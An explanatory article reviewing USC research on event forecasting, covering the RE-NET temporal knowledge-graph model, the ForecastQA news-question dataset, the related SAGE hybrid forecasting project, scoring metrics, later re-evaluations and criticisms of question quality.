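# Xiang Ren's research on event forecasting: Recurrent Event Network and ForecastQA

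## Background: predicting events from databases and from news text

Event forecasting is the task of using information available before an event to predict its outcome, such as whether a government will fall by June or which country a foreign minister will visit next. Two works from the University of Southern California (USC) use very different data for this task. Recurrent Event Network (RE-NET) is a neural network that predicts future entries in a database of dated events. ForecastQA is a collection of 10,392 questions about events in the news, which a model must answer using only articles from before each question's date.

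Both papers came from Xiang Ren's laboratory, with Woojeong Jin as first author. *Recurrent Event Network*, by Jin, Qu and colleagues (2019), first went online in April 2019 and appeared in 2020 at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on natural language processing. *ForecastQA*, by Jin, Khanna and colleagues (2021), went online as a preprint in May 2020 and appeared at the ACL conference in August 2021. Fred Morstatter and Aram Galstyan of USC's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) joined the group for ForecastQA. Ren, who also goes by Sean, is now an associate professor of computer science at USC and chief executive of Sahara AI, a company he co-founded in 2023, as he explained in Alumni Ventures' *Tech Optimist Episode #47*.

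### SAGE, the forecasting project next door

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies, partly funded RE-NET. Under a separate contract, it was also funding a much larger forecasting project at ISI. That project began with a four-year, multi-million-dollar grant to a team led by Galstyan to build a system that combined human and machine forecasts (Dawson, 2017, *USC ISI Leads IARPA Contract for developing Hybrid Forecasting Systems*).

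The result was a website called SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events). Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues (2019), in *SAGE*, gave examples of its questions. One was which of three price bands Japan's Nikkei 225 share index would close in on 11 January 2019. Another was whether Pakistan would carry out or suffer an acknowledged national military attack before 1 February 2019. Forecasters divided 100% among the possible answers. For the Nikkei question, they could see a chart of past prices extended by a machine prediction. The Pakistan question had no such chart, so the site showed how often similar events had appeared in a database of past events.

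The main test of SAGE ran from April to November 2019. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024), written by a large team that included Jin and Ren, compared SAGE with a control group of 538 people who had no charts or machine predictions. Over 398 questions, SAGE's best official forecast had an average Brier score (a measure of error, explained below) of 0.3065, about a tenth lower than the control group's best, 0.3398.

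The machine models' contribution is harder to determine. SAGE's winning entry pooled the control group's forecasts with those of its own 547 people. Benjamin and colleagues later analysed the result and found that this larger pool of people, combined with a better averaging method, accounted for about 97% of the gap. Some of SAGE's forecasters had seen a machine prediction before making their own, so the models also contributed to that 97%. Adding the models' forecasts directly to the pool accounted for only the last few per cent.

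SAGE's models did best on the roughly 45% of questions that came with a series of numbers, such as an interest rate or an oil price. On 153 questions where the team could compare them, an average of two standard statistical methods beat a simple average of human forecasts and fell slightly short of the best human pool. It also clearly beat a recurrent neural network. For events such as elections and resignations, the team's models either covered very few questions or forecast badly. In an interview with ISI, Morstatter gave the example of whether a particular prisoner will go free by a particular date. "There's no dataset you can look at for that," he said.

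RE-NET and ForecastQA both deal with events of this less convenient sort, where no single column of numbers tells most of the story.

### Dated facts and running text

One way to give a machine something to learn from is to boil the news down into a database. Two large ones are ICEWS (the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System) and GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone). Each entry records who did what to whom, and when. An invented but typical one would be:

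(police, arrest, businessman, 14 March 2018)

The four slots are subject, relation, object and time, and researchers call the four together a quadruple. A collection of quadruples is a temporal knowledge graph. Each person, country or organisation is a point in the graph, and each fact is an arrow from its subject to its object, labelled with a relation and a date. The same subject, relation and object can recur on many dates, as when police arrest businessmen on different days.

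The ICEWS extract that Jin and colleagues used for RE-NET covers January to October 2018 and holds about 470,000 events, dated by the day, among 23,033 entities. Their GDELT extract holds nearly 2.3 million events from January 2018 alone, in steps of 15 minutes. The ICEWS extract has only 256 types of relation and the GDELT extract 240, so every recorded event has to fit one of a few hundred types. This makes patterns easy for a learning algorithm to count. Mirtaheri, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, also at ISI, were mining ICEWS at the same time. *Tensor-based method for temporal geopolitical event forecasting* (2019) used past interactions to predict related future ones, including some that had not occurred before.

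The entry omits nearly everything else in the article, such as why the police made the arrest, whether a court is likely to throw the case out, and what the man's lawyer expects next month. Those details may well include the best available clue to what happens next, but a quadruple has no field for them. News text includes them in no fixed form, so a model has to find the right articles among thousands, notice that two of them describe the same event, and work out what date "next Tuesday" refers to. On the project's web page, Jin, Khanna and colleagues stress that even then a model can only make an educated guess, whereas in ordinary question answering the answer is somewhere in the text.

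### Filling gaps, and predicting what comes next

Databases have gaps, and a lot of work on knowledge graphs is about filling them. Suppose the records run from January to October and an entry from June is missing its object, so we know the police arrested somebody but not whom. Working out who it was is called interpolation. Records from July and August can be used as evidence because they lie within the observed period.

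Extrapolation means predicting facts dated after the last observed time, which in this example means from November onwards. Only extrapolation is forecasting, and methods built for interpolation can't simply be reused for it. Many of them learn a numerical description of each date from the events on that date. A future date has no events to learn from, so these methods have no description of it to use, as Jin and colleagues point out in the RE-NET paper.

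Extrapolation can be single-step or multi-step, and multi-step is harder. Suppose the records stop on a Sunday. In single-step prediction, a model forecasts Monday's events, then receives the true ones before forecasting Tuesday's, and so on through the week. In multi-step prediction, it receives nothing after Sunday. To forecast Friday's events, it may first have to predict those of Monday through Thursday, and errors in Monday's forecast can carry over into the later ones.

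Two earlier extrapolation systems, Know-Evolve and DyRep, needed the true preceding events at every step. Jin and colleagues considered this a serious defect for practical forecasting and cited SAGE in support. They are right about questions like SAGE's, which lasted 87 days on average, because a model that needs the previous day's events cannot be used on day 1 to forecast events on day 87. Single-step prediction is enough for an analyst who updates a forecast each morning. Single-step and multi-step scores measure performance on different tasks, so they should not be combined in one ranking.

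### Testing on a past that stands in for the future

The most trustworthy way to test a forecast is to make it and wait for the outcome, but this is slow, so researchers look for quicker tests. SAGE took the slow approach and produced 398 questions in eight months. For much of that time, so few questions had resolved that the team struggled to tell which of its 28 candidate models forecast well.

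Researchers can instead test a model on events that have already happened, by hiding everything after some date and asking the model to predict what came next. They already know the answers, so they can score thousands of predictions at once, and another group can repeat the test on the same data. With a database, they split the events by date. For four of their five datasets, Jin and colleagues trained RE-NET on the earliest 80% of the data, used the next 10% for tuning and kept the latest 10% for the test. ForecastQA does the equivalent for text with its time constraint, which allows a model to use only articles from before the question's date.

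Testing forecasts on past events works only if the forecaster has no access to information from after the question's date. When such information gets through, it is called leakage. With news text, this happens most obviously when a search returns an article that has the wrong date or was updated later. A language model may also have been trained on text written after the question's date. It may then have learned the outcome, in which case a correct answer reflects memory rather than forecasting ability. The same problem arises when researchers ask people in 2021 about events in 2019.

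Databases can also leak later information, and this is harder to notice. Benjamin and colleagues found that some of their sources, including the OECD and the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, revise old figures when they publish new ones. This was a nuisance for a live competition, but in a simulated past it would be leakage, because the March figure that a researcher downloads in December may include corrections that nobody had in March.

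Questions written after the fact also have a subtler problem that no date filter can remove. Their writers know what turned out to be newsworthy and are more likely to ask whether a minister will resign if the minister did resign, so the question's existence hints at the answer. SAGE posted its questions before anyone knew the answers, so they did not have this problem.

### Keeping score

Morstatter told Mesch (2020), in *It's Not Magic, It's Science*, that SAGE's forecasters predicted in April that North Korea would test a missile before July, and it did so in May. One correct prediction is very weak evidence of forecasting skill, and we would also want to know whether the forecasters gave it a probability of 55% or 95%. Researchers therefore average scores over many predictions, and the measure they choose depends on what the model produces.

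A model like RE-NET produces a ranking. Given (police, arrest, ?, 2 November 2018), it sorts every entity in the database from most to least likely, and the tester looks up where the true one landed. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of 1 divided by that position. If the correct answers to three queries come 1st, 2nd and 10th, then

MRR = (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3 = 0.533.

Many papers multiply this by 100 and print 53.3. The measure depends mostly on ranks at the very top of the list. Moving the third answer up from 10th to 5th place would add only 0.033, while moving the second from 2nd to 1st would add 0.167. Hits@k, a cruder measure, is the share of queries for which the correct answer is among the top k. In the same example, Hits@1 is 33%, Hits@3 is 67% and Hits@10 is 100%. Both measures also depend on which rival candidates the tester removes before ranking, a rule known as the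 filter setting.

Neither metric reflects how confident the model was. An entity ranked first gets the same score whether the model gave it a probability of 90% or 2%. Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, doesn't reflect confidence either.

The Brier score does take confidence into account. For each possible answer, take the probability that the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. Add these up for each question, then average over questions. Lower is better, with 0 for perfection and 2 for complete confidence in a wrong answer. On a two-choice question, 70% on the right answer gives

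(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

Had the other answer been right, the same forecast would have scored 0.98.

Squaring the errors penalizes overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% will average 0.42 over many such events. One who says 90% will score 0.02 when the event happens and 1.62 when it doesn't, for a worse average of 0.50, the same as an even guess between two choices. Forecasters therefore get the best long-run score by stating the probability they believe.

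An even guess is also the natural baseline for a Brier score, but its score depends on the number of options. With C options, an even guess scores (C − 1)/C, which is 0.50 for two options and 0.75 for four. A score of 0.60 is therefore worse than an even guess on a yes-or-no question but better than one on a question with four options. SAGE's averages mix questions with two to five options and use a variant of the formula for options that have a natural order, such as price bands, so neither 0.50 nor 0.75 is an exact baseline for them. Some researchers count only the probability of "yes" on a two-option question, which halves every score and gives an even guess 0.25.

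## How RE-NET predicts events, and how well

RE-NET treats a temporal knowledge graph as a series of snapshots, one per time step. It uses the most recent snapshots to calculate a probability for every event that could appear in the next one. Jin and colleagues describe the model as autoregressive, meaning it can use its own predictions as input for later ones, which lets it predict multiple steps ahead.

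### The probability of a single event

The 2018 ICEWS extract allows about 136 billion different combinations of subject, relation and object. RE-NET avoids scoring them all at once by splitting the job into three parts:

p(s, r, o) = p(s) × p(r | s) × p(o | s, r)

Here p(s) is the probability that the subject of an event is, say, the police. Given that subject, p(r | s) is the probability that the relation is "arrest", and p(o | s, r) is the probability that the person they arrest is a businessman. All three also depend on the last m snapshots, with m set to 10. If an entity is rarely in the news, the model goes further back, to the last ten time steps in which that entity took part in an event.

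RE-NET assumes that events on the same day are independent of each other once the past is known, so it calculates the probability of a whole day by multiplying the probabilities of its events. This assumption isn't very realistic. When two presidents meet, both often make statements that day, but RE-NET can't use any of these events to predict the others because it only uses earlier days.

The model stores the past in three kinds of state, each of them a list of numbers. H_t summarises the whole graph up to time t and feeds into p(s). The history of one entity, h_t(s), feeds into p(r | s). The history of one entity under one relation, such as the police and their arrests, is h_t(s, r), and it feeds into p(o | s, r). After each snapshot, recurrent neural networks (RNNs) update all three:

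H_t = RNN₁(g(G_t), H_{t−1})

h_t(s, r) = RNN₂(g(N_t(s)), H_t, h_{t−1}(s, r))

h_t(s) = RNN₃(g(N_t(s)), H_t, h_{t−1}(s))

G_t is the set of all events at time t, and N_t(s) is the set of those involving s. An RNN uses the same calculation at each step to combine its previous state with new input. RE-NET uses a gated recurrent unit, a type of RNN that learns how much of each number in the state to keep and how much to overwrite.

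The function g, the aggregator, summarises an entity's neighbours in a vector of fixed length, however many there are. The police, for example, may deal with two people one day and fifty the next. Jin and colleagues tried a plain average of the neighbours' vectors and a weighted average before settling on a relational graph convolutional network. This multiplies each neighbour's vector by a matrix specific to the relation, adds up the results, and adds a transformed copy of the entity's own vector. An arrest and a treaty with the same partner therefore affect the summary differently. The model does this twice, so the summary also includes information from the neighbours' neighbours. To summarise the whole graph, the model takes the largest value in each position across all the entity summaries.

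To predict an object, RE-NET joins three vectors end to end: a fixed one for the subject, a fixed one for the relation, and the current h(s, r). It multiplies the result by a set of learned weights for each candidate, which gives every candidate a score. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(o | s, r) = exp(score of o) / sum of exp(score) over all candidates

Suppose there are only three candidates, a businessman, a journalist and a protester, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If p(s) is 0.1 for the police and p(r | s) is 0.3 for "arrest", the event (police, arrest, businessman) has a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.665, or about 0.02.

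Training adjusts all the vectors and weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σ [log p(o | s, r) + λ₁ log p(r | s) + λ₂ log p(s)]

where the sum runs over the events in the training data. If the police did arrest the businessman, the first term adds 0.41 to the loss. If they arrested the protester, it adds 2.41. Jin and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.1, because their tests ask for missing entities and not for missing relations. During training the model always receives the true history, so it gets no practice at working from its own mistaken predictions.

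### Predicting several days ahead

Suppose the records stop on a Sunday and we want a forecast for Tuesday. RE-NET first samples 1,000 subjects for Monday from p(s). It scores every combination of relation and object for these subjects and keeps the 1,000 most probable triples as a generated graph for Monday. The model updates its states as if this graph were real, then computes the probabilities for Tuesday. To forecast Wednesday, it would also generate a graph for Tuesday, and so on.

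In the example above, (police, arrest, businessman), with a probability of 0.02, may well make the top 1,000. The journalist's arrest, at 0.007, is less likely to. Once in the graph, a 2% event counts as much as a 20% one. If the update raises the businessman's score for Tuesday from 2 to 3 and leaves the other two scores unchanged, his probability as the object of an arrest rises to 0.844. If the police actually arrested the journalist on Monday, Tuesday's forecast now depends on an arrest that did not happen.

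Strictly speaking, Tuesday's probabilities should be an average over every possible Monday:

p(Tuesday | past) = Σ p(Tuesday | Monday, past) × p(Monday | past)

RE-NET uses one generated graph for an intermediate day because there are far too many possible graphs to sum over. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that several graphs would give a better estimate, but they use one for speed. Generating a single day in ICEWS can require scoring 5.9 billion triples. The generated graph contains only likely events, whereas a real day in the ICEWS extract has about 1,550 events on average, including some unexpected ones.

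### The original results

Jin and colleagues tested the model on events from the test period with the subject or object missing. They used GDELT, ICEWS extracts from 2014 and 2018, WIKI and YAGO. WIKI and YAGO contain facts that last for years, such as a footballer playing for a club, and Jin and colleagues split each fact into one entry for every year it held.

RE-NET had the highest MRR on all five datasets. On ICEWS18, the 2018 extract, it scored 42.93, compared with 36.85 for ConvE, a method that ignores dates and puts all training events into one graph. RE-NET's lead over the next-best method was about five points on ICEWS14, three on GDELT and WIKI, and one on YAGO.

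ConvE came closest to RE-NET on ICEWS18 even though it has no notion of time. Most of the temporal methods were badly suited to the task. TA-DistMult and HyTE are designed to fill gaps in existing data, so Jin and colleagues had to give them random values for future dates. Know-Evolve does predict future events, but it multiplies each candidate's score by the time since either entity was last active. In daily data many events share a date, so after the first one the elapsed time is zero and every candidate for the next gets a score of zero. The original code then ranked all the tied candidates first, including the right one. Jin and colleagues gave ties their average rank instead, and Know-Evolve's MRR on ICEWS18 came out at 3.27. Beating it by 40 points is weak evidence of how well RE-NET predicts, and the comparison with ConvE is much more informative.

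They also removed or replaced parts of the model to find out which ones mattered (MRR):

| Version of RE-NET | ICEWS18 | GDELT |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 33.46 | 38.10 |
| No generated graphs, history stops after training | 40.05 | 38.72 |
| Full model, with generated graphs | 42.93 | 40.42 |
| True history at every step | 44.33 | 41.80 |

On ICEWS18, removing the aggregator hurts RE-NET the most, leaving it worse than ConvE. The generated graphs add 2.88 points, about two-thirds of what the true history would add, which is good evidence that they contain useful information. But the version whose history stops after training gets 93% of the full score, so RE-NET's success probably comes mostly from learning stable patterns, such as which countries regularly deal with each other, and much less from following events day by day.

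RE-NET's lead over ConvE shrinks as the forecasts reach further ahead. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the generated graphs, which get worse as the sequence grows. In the individual predictions they examined, the model did well when an entity kept dealing with the same partner, and when events followed a regular sequence, such as an arrest followed by the use of force against the same people. It failed when the entity's history was unrelated to the answer.

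### Which candidates to remove before ranking

All the scores above depend on a filter setting that later researchers consider wrong for forecasting. For example, the right answer to the query (Obama, visit, ?, 25 January 2015) is India. A model might rank Germany first, then France, Japan and India, while the database lists visits by Obama to the first three on other dates.

- In the raw setting, the tester removes nothing. India is fourth and the reciprocal rank is 0.25. This is a bit harsh when a query has several right answers, because the others count as errors.
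- The static filter removes every other candidate that forms a recorded triple on any date. Germany, France and Japan all disappear, India moves up to first place, and the reciprocal rank is 1.
- The time-aware filter removes only other answers that are correct for the same date. Obama visited none of the three that day, so India stays fourth.

The static filter was invented for databases without dates, where a recorded triple is simply true. In forecasting, it removes many of the mistakes the test should count. A model can rank all of an entity's past partners first without being penalized for the wrong ones.

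In 2023, Gastinger, Sztyler and colleagues reported in *Comparing Apples and Oranges?* that CyGNet, a model that relies heavily on copying past facts, had the best MRR on all five of their datasets with the static filter but on none with the time-aware filter.

Jin and colleagues used the static filter for their main results. They also published raw scores, which are much lower. RE-NET's raw score on ICEWS18 is 26.62, for example, but it still ranks first on all five datasets. The filter therefore inflated the scores but did not create RE-NET's lead over the methods of its day.

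### The 2023 re-test

Gastinger and colleagues found that no two published models in the field had been evaluated under identical settings. Some papers compared the scores of single-step models with RE-NET's multi-step scores, which was unfair to RE-NET. RE-GCN, a later graph network that can make both kinds of prediction, scores 29.03 on ICEWS18 in multi-step prediction and 32.58 in single-step prediction. On WIKI, the gap is 16 points.

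There was also a problem with the version of ICEWS14 in the RE-NET paper. It had no separate validation set, so the test set was used both for choosing the best version of the model and for the final score. Researchers who do this risk picking whichever version happens to suit the test questions. The re-test used a different version of ICEWS14 with a proper validation set, along with the time-aware filter throughout. RE-NET competed with three other models in the multi-step setting (MRR):

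| Dataset | RE-NET, original paper | RE-NET, re-test | Best of the three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS18 | 42.93 | 27.86 | 29.03 (RE-GCN) |
| ICEWS14 | 45.71 | 37.00 | 37.82 (RE-GCN) |
| GDELT | 40.42 | 19.71 | 19.64 (RE-GCN) |
| YAGO | 65.16 | 58.21 | 75.40 (RE-GCN) |
| WIKI | 51.97 | 49.47 | 63.99 (TLogic) |

RE-NET is a close second on both ICEWS datasets. It is first on GDELT by 0.07 points, but Gastinger and colleagues could run each model only once, so this is best treated as a tie. On YAGO and WIKI it is last of the four models by a wide margin. All three competitors came out after RE-NET, so the re-test shows that later models caught up with it or overtook it. The re-test did not include ConvE or other methods that ignore time, so it does not show how large RE-NET's advantage over ConvE would be with the better filter.

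### How far repetition alone gets you

RE-NET's poor results on YAGO and WIKI are odd, because these datasets look easy. *History Repeats Itself* (Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues, 2024) reports that 92.7% of YAGO's test facts and 87.0% of WIKI's had occurred at an earlier date. For example, a footballer who played for a club last year usually plays for it this year. The share is 64.9% for GDELT and 50.4% for ICEWS18.

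They built a baseline that mainly predicts repeats. It gives each past occurrence of a triple a weight of 2^(−λd), where d is the number of time steps since it happened, and adds up the weights. With λ at 0, the baseline counts past occurrences, so it predicts that Bayern Munich, the club with the most titles since 2001, will win the German football league in 2010. With λ at 1 or more, the latest occurrence outweighs all earlier ones together, so it predicts Wolfsburg, the 2009 champion. The baseline chooses a λ for each relation using the validation data. For triples that have never occurred, it uses how often an entity appears as the object of that relation with any subject.

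The baseline has no neural network and needs no training beyond choosing these settings. Yet it beat all 11 published methods in the comparison on YAGO and GDELT, and came third on WIKI. On ICEWS18 most of the published methods did better, and the best had an MRR of 33.7 against the baseline's 28.7. The comparison was single-step and did not include RE-NET, so we can't conclude that the baseline would beat RE-NET's multi-step MRR of 27.86.

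Lee, Ahrabian and colleagues (2023), a USC team that included Jin, compared RE-NET with two simple rules for multi-step forecasting in *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning*. On ICEWS18, RE-NET's first choice was right for 18.4% of queries, compared with 12.1% for picking the most frequent past answer and 7.4% for picking the most recent. So RE-NET does learn more about political events than simple counting captures. These rules used only a limited stretch of history and were not tuned to each relation, so they are a weaker test than the 2024 baseline.

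It is less clear why a neural network would fail to learn that footballers mostly stay at their clubs. Gastinger and colleagues examined RE-GCN's errors on YAGO and found 525 queries where the right answer had held the year before, but the model predicted something that had never occurred. They did not examine RE-NET, but it may well have a similar weakness.

### Language models and newer tests

Lee and colleagues tested whether a general language model could do this task without being trained for it. They gave GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, a list of up to 100 past facts and had it fill in the next one. In multi-step prediction, with the better of two ways of choosing the facts, its first choice was right for 15.5% of queries on ICEWS18, compared with 18.4% for RE-NET. On YAGO, it was right for 68.8%, compared with 53.4% for RE-NET.

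The model's training data may have included the events it was asked to predict. To test for this, Lee and colleagues replaced the names of all entities and relations with arbitrary numbers, and the share of correct first choices hardly changed. The model couldn't have been recalling what happened to a country identified only by a number, so it must have been continuing patterns in the list.

Newer systems combine the two approaches. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) connect a graph encoder to a language model in *STK-Adapter*. They argue that earlier attempts lost much of the graph's information, partly because fine-tuning the language model gradually diluted it.

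Graph methods without a language model have improved too. *DyHist* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an MRR of 40.30 on ICEWS18 with the time-aware filter. RE-NET's original score, from six years before, was higher at 42.93 because it used the static filter, so DyHist's result is much stronger than that comparison suggests. DyHist also works in single steps, so its score can't be compared with RE-NET's 27.86 either. It raises the scores of triples that have occurred before, with a separate strength for each relation, but it still did better on repeated facts than on new ones.

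Such models are hard to scale and to keep up to date. In *TGB 2.0*, Gastinger, Huang and colleagues (2024) assembled much larger datasets, including 15.5 million ICEWS events from 1995 to 2022, and most methods could not run on the largest ones. In *History Repeats*, Mirtaheri, Rostami and Galstyan (2023) used RE-NET to study what happens when a model trains further on new events only. The model tends to lose older patterns, so they mixed in selected old events and limited changes to the most important weights. They tested filling in missing events, but a forecasting system that takes in news every day would face the same problem.

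A more basic criticism is that the test supplies part of the answer. A query such as (police, arrest, ?, 2 November) already reveals that the police will arrest someone that day. In RE-NET's terms, the test measures only p(o | s, r), not p(s) or p(r | s). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TKGB*, therefore tried a harder task, in which a model receives only the subject and has to predict both the relation and the object. One of their tests used GDELT events from 28 August to 27 September 2026, with no retraining on recent data. They did not include RE-NET. The most similar model they tested, RE-GCN, included on average only 3.5% of the actual events in its top 100 predictions, barely more than the 3.1% for a simple count of past co-occurrences. INFER, which learns logical rules, reached 19.4%, and G2S, which uses a language model, reached 22.1%.

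## ForecastQA: how the questions were made and how models answered them

ForecastQA's questions are in ordinary English and can be about anything in the news. One example is whether primary schools in Europe will admit non-vaccinated children around September 2019. A query to RE-NET, by contrast, has to use one of a few hundred relation types.

Each question Q comes with a date t_Q and a set of choices C, which is either yes and no or four possible answers. There is also a corpus A of news articles. To answer the question, a model may use only

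{a in A : date of a < t_Q}

and it must return one of the choices. Jin and colleagues define t_Q as the last date on which the question still counts as a forecast. For the question about schools, a model might find articles from the spring about measles outbreaks or proposed vaccination laws, and infer from them what schools are likely to do. It can't look up what the schools did in September.

The example is also a bit vague. Vaccination rules differed between European countries in 2019, so the right answer depends on which schools the question's writer meant.

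### Writing and checking the questions

The corpus contains 509,776 articles from 2015 to 2019. Jin and colleagues showed paid online crowd workers an article from 2019 and had them write a question that it answered, phrased as if the event had not happened yet. This article, called the gold article, is withheld from the models. Four-choice questions also needed three plausible wrong answers.

Three other workers then checked whether each question could be answered with an educated guess from common sense or past events, but not with certainty before the gold article came out. This check removed 31% of the questions, so workers must have written about 15,000.

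The final set has 10,392 questions, of which 5,903 are yes-no and 4,489 are four-choice. Jin and colleagues used 8,210 for training, 1,090 for tuning and 1,092 for the test. The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent, since the counts after filtering, 5,704 and 4,513, add up to 175 fewer questions than the final set.

### Questions that are not forecasts

Some of the paper's examples should have failed the check. One is about the tennis player Coco Gauff's age in July 2019, which anyone could have worked out years ahead from her public date of birth. Another is about the host of the 2020 Olympics, though Tokyo had won the bid in 2013. A model can answer either question without forecasting, by recalling a fact or finding it in an old article.

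It isn't clear how these questions got through. Workers who didn't know when the Olympic committee chooses a host may have assumed that nobody knew the answer yet. People also disagree a lot about what makes a good forecasting question. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) built a later dataset, Daily Oracle, and had four people rate 60 of its questions on seven criteria, including whether the answer was knowable in advance. The raters' agreement averaged 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three crowd workers per question therefore can't filter out bad questions very reliably.

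The best-known criticism of ForecastQA came from Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, which introduced a rival dataset, Autocast. They call ForecastQA's questions "often nonsensical or ambiguous" and blame this on crowd workers who had no forecasting experience and gave too little context. One of their examples begins "To how many people will the Representative of an internet speak", and another, about July 2019, includes the words "will an article say there were no volunteers in 2016". The second example looks like a side effect of the method, because its writer had an article in view and turned a sentence from it into a question about what an article would say.

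Zou and colleagues report that "a high percentage" of the questions have such problems, but they don't give a number or explain how they counted. They also had a competing dataset to promote. Still, their examples are clearly bad questions, and the ones about Gauff and the Olympics also support their criticism. Dai and colleagues repeat the criticism without adding new evidence. Jin and colleagues do not address it on the project's web page and do not appear to have published a reply elsewhere.

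It's hard to know how much the bad questions affect the scores without a proper count of them. Nonsensical questions should lower every model's score towards chance. Questions with known answers should favour models that can search the news, since an old article may state the answer.

### Writing questions with the answer in hand

Even ForecastQA's sensible questions may hint at the answer, because their writers already knew the outcomes. Basing the questions on news reports makes this worse, because the reports rarely cover things that didn't happen and often include details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand.

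Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found an extreme example in Daily Oracle. The question was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Before the event, any reasonable forecaster would have said no, but one who knows that the questions come from news articles should say yes, because there is hardly any other reason to ask.

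Paleka and colleagues also measured how much such clues help a model. They trained DeBERTa, a fairly small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions in a dataset and tested it on the later ones, without giving it any articles. On Daily Oracle's four-choice questions, it got up to 80% right, compared with 25% for guessing. When they generated new questions with a newer language model and better instructions, DeBERTa still got 55%. On yes-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, which people write before the outcome is known, it got 55% and 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

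They did not test ForecastQA, and people rather than language models wrote its questions, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to it. But ForecastQA has the same kind of risk, and the original paper includes a very similar experiment. Jin and colleagues trained a closed-book model, which is given the question and the choices but no articles, and it did much better than chance.

Later datasets have tried to fix the problem in several ways. Autocast avoids it by taking 6,707 questions, written before the outcome, from forecasting tournaments. However, the supply of such questions is limited, and *FutureSim* (2026) points out that they concentrate on topics such as sports, cryptocurrency and US politics. Some tournament-based datasets also include questions whose answers a model can deduce from the fact that they have already resolved.

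Other researchers still start from news articles but use stricter rules. Dai and colleagues had a language model write one question with the answer yes and one with the answer no for each article, so that a model would gain nothing by always answering yes. A language model then gave each question up to two points on each of the seven criteria, and they kept those with at least 13 out of 14. One of their published examples is still about how many US states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 would cross. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse's path many years in advance, so this question has the same flaw as the one about Gauff's age.

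The instructions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) rule out questions about facts known before the article's publication. They also rule out yes-no and multiple-choice questions and ask for answers of one to three words, so models can't get clues from wrong choices. *FutureSim* produced 330 questions from more than 10,000 articles, while ForecastQA kept 69% of the questions its workers wrote. These figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that ForecastQA's filter was lenient by current standards.

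### How the models work

Most of the models in the ForecastQA paper first search for relevant articles and then read them.

The search uses BM25, a standard formula that scores an article by the words it shares with the question. In a common version, the score is

score = Σ IDF(w) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL))

where the sum runs over the words w in the question. Here f is the number of times w appears in the article, and L is the article's length divided by the average length. IDF(w) is larger for rare words, so "non-vaccinated" counts for much more than "schools". The constant k limits the benefit of repetition. With k at 1.2 and an article of average length, a word that appears once contributes 1 times its IDF, and a word that appears five times contributes only 1.77 times. The constant b controls how much long articles lose for their length.

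The model takes the ten highest-scoring articles from before the question's date. BM25 matches words, not meanings, so it can miss a useful article about "immunisation" when the question is about vaccines. But because it is so simple, it has no learned associations that could let later events influence the results. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, they still got articles about US politics near the top, probably because the search engine had learned from the Capitol riot of January 2021. They recommend similarly simple methods for testing forecasts on past events.

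BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, then does the reading. It takes in a question, one choice and one article together, and turns them into a vector. With ten articles and four choices, that makes 40 vectors per question. For each choice, the model has to combine ten vectors into one, and Jin and colleagues tried different ways of doing this:

- Pooling takes the largest value in each position. Two short vectors, (0.2, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.1), would become (0.7, 0.9). The order of the articles makes no difference.
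- A recurrent network, similar to the ones in RE-NET, reads the vectors in order of publication. In principle it can learn that a report from last week matters more than one from last year, or that a dispute is getting worse.

The last layer turns the combined vector into a score for each choice, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The closed-book version skips the search and gives BERT only the question and the choice. The best model combines a model that uses articles with a closed-book one, so it can use information learned in training when the articles don't help.

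### Articles added little

The main results on the test set were:

| Method | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 37.8% | – |
| Closed-book BERT-large | 57.6% | 0.543 |
| Best model, with articles | 60.1% | 0.589 |

(The conference's official abstract, also by Jin and colleagues, gives 61.0% for the best model, but the final paper has 60.1%.)

The closed-book model scores almost 20 points above random choice, and ten news articles add only 2.5 more. On 1,092 questions, that is about 27 extra correct answers. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so some of the gain could be luck.

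The closed-book model can't have memorised the outcomes, because BERT came out in 2018 and the gold articles date from 2019. Its score must come from a mix of background knowledge, such as which teams usually win, and clues in the way the workers wrote the questions and wrong answers. We can't tell from the published scores how much each contributes. One way to find out more would be to show a model only the choices. If it still did well, the clues would have to be in the choices.

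Retrieval improved accuracy more on Autocast, another forecasting dataset, than on ForecastQA. Zou and colleagues compared the language model T5 without articles to a version that read ten articles, which BM25 had found and a second model had re-ranked. With articles, the largest model's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 65.4% on true-false questions and from 26.8% to 35.8% on multiple-choice ones. The models, articles and questions all differ between the two studies, so it's hard to say which of these explains the larger gains.

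The Brier scores further weaken the case that articles help. The closed-book model has the better score, 0.543 against 0.589. Assigning equal probability to every answer on the test set's 584 yes-no questions and 508 four-choice questions would score 0.616, and the best model is only slightly better than that.

On yes-no questions alone, the best model scores 0.537, which is worse than the 0.50 for an even guess, probably because the model is overconfident. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 80% scores 0.56. The two published figures imply that the best model scores about 0.65 on the four-choice questions, which is better than the 0.75 for an even guess.

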